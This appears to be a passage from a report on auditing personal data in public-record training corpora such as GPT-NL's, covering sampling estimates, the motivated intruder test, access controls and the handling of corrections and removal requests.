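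Two people who check the same documents separately can also estimate how many details they both overlooked. Suppose the first finds 40 details that the tool missed, the second finds 36, and 30 appear on both lists. The second checker found 30 of the first one's 40, or 75%. If the second checker's 36 details are also about 75% of all those the tool missed, the tool missed about 48. Together the checkers found 46, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because checkers tend to miss the same details.

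A simple random sample may contain very few of the most sensitive records. Imagine a corpus of 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are compulsory-care rulings. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 rulings. The builder can instead draw a separate random sample from each type of record, with extra documents from the riskiest type:

| Record type | Documents | Checked | Faulty | Rate | Estimated faulty in corpus |
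|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazette notices | 80,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 800 |
| Council minutes | 18,000 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 360 |
| Compulsory-care rulings | 2,000 | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 150 |

The checkers found faults in 39 of the 1,000 documents sampled, or 3.9%, but the rate for the whole corpus is lower because the sample contains so many rulings. Adding up the last column gives 1,310 faulty documents, or about 1.3% of the corpus. The builder should also publish the separate rates, because the rate for rulings is much higher than the overall rate.

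Bad scans, documents full of tables and pages where the tool found nothing also deserve extra checks. For GPT-NL, van Oort and colleagues inspected text that only just passed their quality filters, to see the worst of what remained in each collection. They did this before the software replaced personal data, so it didn't test the replacement, but a builder could check borderline cases the same way after that step. Checking documents that look suspicious is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't measure how common faults are, so the builder should count these documents separately from the random sample.

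### What a clean sample supports

The GPT-NL team found no missed personal details in the 100 documents it checked. Finding none in a larger sample would be more reassuring.

Suppose a share p of all documents contains a missed detail. The chance that a random sample of n documents includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

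The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For a sample of 100 documents, the limit is 3%. If 3% of the corpus were faulty, about one such sample in 20 would contain no faulty documents.

The corpus contains more than 750,000 court rulings. At a rate of 3%, up to 22,500 of them could contain a missed detail. This is an upper limit based on the sample, and the real number may be far lower.

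To support a limit of 0.1%, the team would need to check about 3,000 documents and find no misses, and as many as 750 of the rulings could still be faulty. The rulings average about 3,000 tokens, or perhaps 2,000 words. At 200 words a minute, one person would need 500 hours to read 3,000 of them, or about three months of full-time work. That is a modest amount of work for a national language model project but a large amount for a university team. A single miss would raise the required sample to about 4,700 documents, and two would raise it to about 6,300. If the builder improves the tool after finding a miss, the next test needs a new sample, because the tool's makers have seen the answers to the old one.

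The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every document had the same chance of selection. Van Oort and colleagues do not report how they chose theirs.
- The sample came from the records in question. The GPT-NL corpus also includes books, council papers and scientific articles. If only five of the 100 documents were rulings, a clean result for those five would allow a failure rate of up to 45% among rulings. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small sample, so this figure comes from the full formula.)
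- The checkers noticed every fault. If they would notice only 80% of faulty documents, the limit rises from 3% to 3.75%.

The rate also counts documents rather than people, so a list of grants that exposes 40 recipients counts as one failure, the same as a letter that exposes one person.

### The motivated intruder test

Checking a sample shows how many personal details were missed, but not whether they identify anyone. In the motivated intruder test, a competent outsider tries to identify people from the cleaned data. Guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), titled *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, requires organisations to use this test when they assess whether information is anonymous. The guidance has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025, so it may change.

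The imagined intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and may ask around or advertise for people who know more. The ICO's list of likely sources includes the Land Registry, local newspapers, genealogy sites and AI chatbots. The intruder might be a journalist, a stalker, an estranged partner or a curious local resident. For particularly valuable data, the organisation should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to break the law. A lucky guess does not count as identification, because the intruder must have some certainty that the information is about one person and not another.

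Elliot, Mackey and O'Hara (2020), in *The Anonymisation Decision-Making Framework*, divide such a test into four stages. The testers gather information about people, convert it to the same form as the data, try to match the two, and have someone else verify the matches. The guide deals with tables, but its authors expect the same principles to hold for text. For a corpus of public records, the test could run like this:

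1. **Choose the scenarios.** In one, a stranger picks out unusual passages and tries to name the people in them. In another, the tester knows that a particular person is in the corpus, as a neighbour would, and tries to find that person's records.
2. **Search by hand.** The tester puts distinctive phrases into a search engine, then looks for the facts in newspapers, registers and social media.
3. **Search with a language model.** A model with web access gets the same passages and a fixed number of searches. For sensitive records, the builder should run the model locally, so that the passages don't go to an outside company.
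4. **Record a name and a confidence level for each passage.** Someone with access to the originals then checks the answers.

The builder should run the searches twice, once with the whole web available and once with the original records blocked. The first run shows how easily a reader can trace a passage to Starrow's website. The second shows how much the text would still reveal if Starrow took the minutes down.

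Confidence levels matter because a real intruder can't look up the right answers. Elliot and colleagues add up the testers' confidence levels to get the number of matches the testers expect to be correct. Suppose a model names 20 people and the confidence levels it gives add up to 12. If 11 names are right, and they are mostly the ones with the highest confidence levels, an intruder could rely on those levels. If only one name is right, the intruder would have no good way to pick it out from the 19 wrong ones. How much that one correct match matters depends on how sensitive the record is.

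Testers need permission, because British law makes it an offence, subject to some defences, to re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. The list of successful matches also needs strong protection, because an attacker could use it to see exactly which records to target.

#### What passing means

A corpus passes if the testers, with the time and tools they had, couldn't identify anyone in the passages they tried. If those were 100 randomly chosen passages, the 3/n rule applies again, and the same methods might still identify people in up to 3% of the others. If the testers chose unusual passages, passing is more reassuring, but it doesn't give a rate for the whole corpus.

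Elliot and colleagues list reasons why a real attack could be more successful than a test. Testers obey the law and divide their time among many people, while a stalker may spend weeks on one. In one of their earlier tests, gathering information on 100 people took about three person-months. Testers also can't reproduce what a sister or a colleague knows. A benchmark such as RAT-Bench can help a builder choose a tool, but it can't replace a test on the actual records.

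The test result also goes out of date. The ICO describes a public authority that is asked every year for statistics about the people in one of its programmes. It releases the statistics for three years but refuses in the fourth. By then the programme has fewer participants, a high-profile event has made people more curious about the participants, and press reports have made more information public. A corpus builder should repeat the test when a major case reaches the news or a new source goes online.

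### Open download, restricted access and licence terms

Once a corpus is public, the builder has almost no control over it. GPT-NL's public corpus is an open download under a CC BY licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it if they credit the source. The ICO warns that it is almost impossible to retract public data if people later turn out to be identifiable in it. Other kinds of release leave the builder with more control:

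| Release | What the builder can enforce | What remains outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Which version is on its own page | Who has copies and what they do with them |
| Download after registration | Who gets the file directly; a working address for notices | Copies that users pass on |
| Access on request, under an agreement | Who gets the data and for what purpose; an end to future access | What recipients do on their own computers |
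| Access only inside the builder's secure system | Copying, outputs and corrections to the single copy | What users read and remember |
| Licence ban on re-identification | A legal claim against a user caught breaking it | Private searches that nobody notices |

Registration is easy to require. Elliot and colleagues suggest that people could state how they plan to use an open dataset before downloading it. A licence can also ban users from identifying people in the data, but the ban is hard to enforce because a neighbour who identifies the Hasketts has no reason to tell anyone. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) recommends terms of use only if the builder has a clear way to enforce them.

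Secure systems suit research better than model training. A researcher who counts permits only needs to take out a table, which the builder can check first. A developer wants to take out a model, which may have memorised some of the text and is harder to inspect than a table.

Restricting access also means that fewer outsiders can examine the corpus and report faults. Baack and colleagues value open datasets partly because auditors can inspect them, though they accept that some datasets need restrictions. A builder can set access by type of record, for example by offering company notices as an open download but requiring an agreement for compulsory-care rulings. A report published on the French government's website Vie publique similarly proposes that professional users could get court rulings with fewer redactions, under agreements with the Cour de cassation that set out safeguards.

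### When the source changes its record

In Catalonia, AOC manages the withdrawal, correction and republication of faulty minutes almost every week, but copies made before a correction remain unchanged.

Under the *Conditions générales d'utilisation pour la réutilisation des données* (2022) of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court, anyone who reuses its published rulings must keep their copies up to date and state the date of the last update. The court recommends updating at least every 72 hours. If someone complains to a reuser that a name is still visible, the reuser must forward the complaint immediately and hide the name until the court corrects the ruling. The court can suspend a reuser's access for breaking the terms, or end it for serious or repeated breaches, but neither penalty deletes copies already downloaded.

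The same terms forbid reusers from adding or removing redactions on their own initiative, except to temporarily hide names the court missed. Read literally, this would prevent a corpus builder from deleting "a retired ferry pilot" from a ruling, even though data protection law may favour the deletion. A builder who wants to remove more identifying details from French rulings should ask the court first.

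#### Keeping track of versions

To apply a correction, the builder must know which record each entry came from. Dutch rulings have an ECLI, a standard European case number described in the Dutch judiciary's technical documentation (Rechtspraak, 2019). But an identifier does not always show which version of a record was used. WetSuite, a guide to Dutch legal data, warns that parliament's data service may replace a draft report with the final one under the same identifier.

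A builder should store the date each record was copied and a hash, a short code calculated from the record's text. Changing one letter produces a different hash, so a program can revisit the source regularly and flag every record that has changed. If a record has disappeared, the program can suspend the entry until someone finds out why. A council, for example, may have withdrawn a minute for privacy reasons, or it may only have redesigned its website.

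Source identifiers lead back to the original names, so the builder can keep the identifiers in a private index and give each public entry an arbitrary number. Outsiders then can't check where an individual document came from, but they can still check the origin of each collection, which GPT-NL's public metadata describes.

#### Removal requests

Many corpora have a removal procedure for copyright owners but not for people named in the text. For example, HPLT, a European project that builds multilingual corpora, asks complainants in its notice policy to identify the copyrighted work (HPLT, 2023). Mrs Haskett does not own the copyright in Starrow's minutes, so the procedure does not cover her complaint.

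Derived copies of a corpus add another step to removal. The page for one cleaned version of HPLT on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, refers people who want data removed from the next release to the original creators. Even if the creators agree, the text remains in the cleaned version until its maintainers update it.

The Stack, a collection of computer code, has a more developed system. Baack and colleagues describe a tool that lets programmers check whether their code is included, and an opt-out that verifies their identity through their accounts on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Mrs Haskett has no account on Starrow's website to verify her identity. She also appears in the corpus as Edith Marlow, so a search for her real name would not find her. She would need to search by council, meeting date or file number, and the builder would use its private index to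 find the entry. A public search box for real names would be easier for her, but it would be just as useful to a stalker.

Early plans for GPT-NL included removing the names of people who had asked to opt out, according to Lensink in *De waarde van een Nederlands taalmodel*. A list of names is simple to apply, but it may remove mentions of other people with the same name. The list is also sensitive, because it names people who are trying not to be found.

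#### Telling users

The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data at their request to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An open download with no registration makes that duty hard to fulfil. The Dutch national library (KB) asks people who use its literary texts to send their contact details. In *Digital Library for Dutch Literature (DBNL) dataset*, it promises to tell those who do about changes to the dataset.

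Some copies of a dataset will survive after it is taken down. BREIN, a Dutch copyright group, had a large training dataset taken offline, but BREIN's director said it was difficult to establish whether AI companies had already used the data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch copyright group shuts down AI training dataset*. Baack and colleagues regard old versions that stay online as an unsolved problem. Even so, Elliot and colleagues advise taking a faulty dataset down at once, because some of the people in it may not yet have been harmed.

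A correction can even draw attention to what it removes. Anyone with both versions of a corpus can compare them, and if only one document has changed, its earlier version probably exposes private information. The builder can make such documents harder to find by releasing corrections in large batches together with routine changes. It should also keep the existing surrogates, because new ones in each version would expose missed names, as they do in duplicates.

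#### Models trained on the old version

GPT-NL 1.0 has been in testing with partner organisations since February 2026, and a public version is expected at the end of the year, according to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* (2026). If a Dutch court hid a name in a ruling in March, version 1.0 would already have been trained on the corpus as it was before the change. The developer can use the corrected text for the next version and meanwhile block the name in the model's answers or try unlearning. The developer also needs a record of which version of the corpus each model was trained on, to know which models a correction affects. A chatbot that looks up records in a database is much easier to correct, because replacing the document changes the next answer.

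### A checklist for privacy statements

The questions below apply to any public-record corpus. The last column answers them for GPT-NL, whose builders disclose more than most.

| Question | A good answer | GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|
| What did the builder try to remove? | A list that covers names and indirect identifiers, with a rule for public roles | Names of people who are not public figures, addresses, contact details and numbers; no category for events such as an accident |
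| How many documents did people check, and how did the builder choose them? | A random sample from each record type | 100; method of selection not reported |
| What did the checkers see? | Originals without the tool's marks | Not reported |
| How many details did the tool miss? | A rate and an upper limit for each record type | None in the sample, which allows up to 3% of documents if the sample was random |
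| Did anyone try to identify people? | A dated test with search engines and language models | No test reported |
| Who still has the original text? | Nobody, or a named organisation with a deletion date | TNO's software saves the output of every stage |
| Who can get the corpus? | Access that matches the sensitivity of each collection | Anyone |
| Does the builder follow corrections at the source? | Regular checks and numbered versions | No procedure reported |
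| How can a person in the records ask for removal? | A contact, a deadline and a search by source document | An opt-out in early plans; no procedure reported with the corpus |
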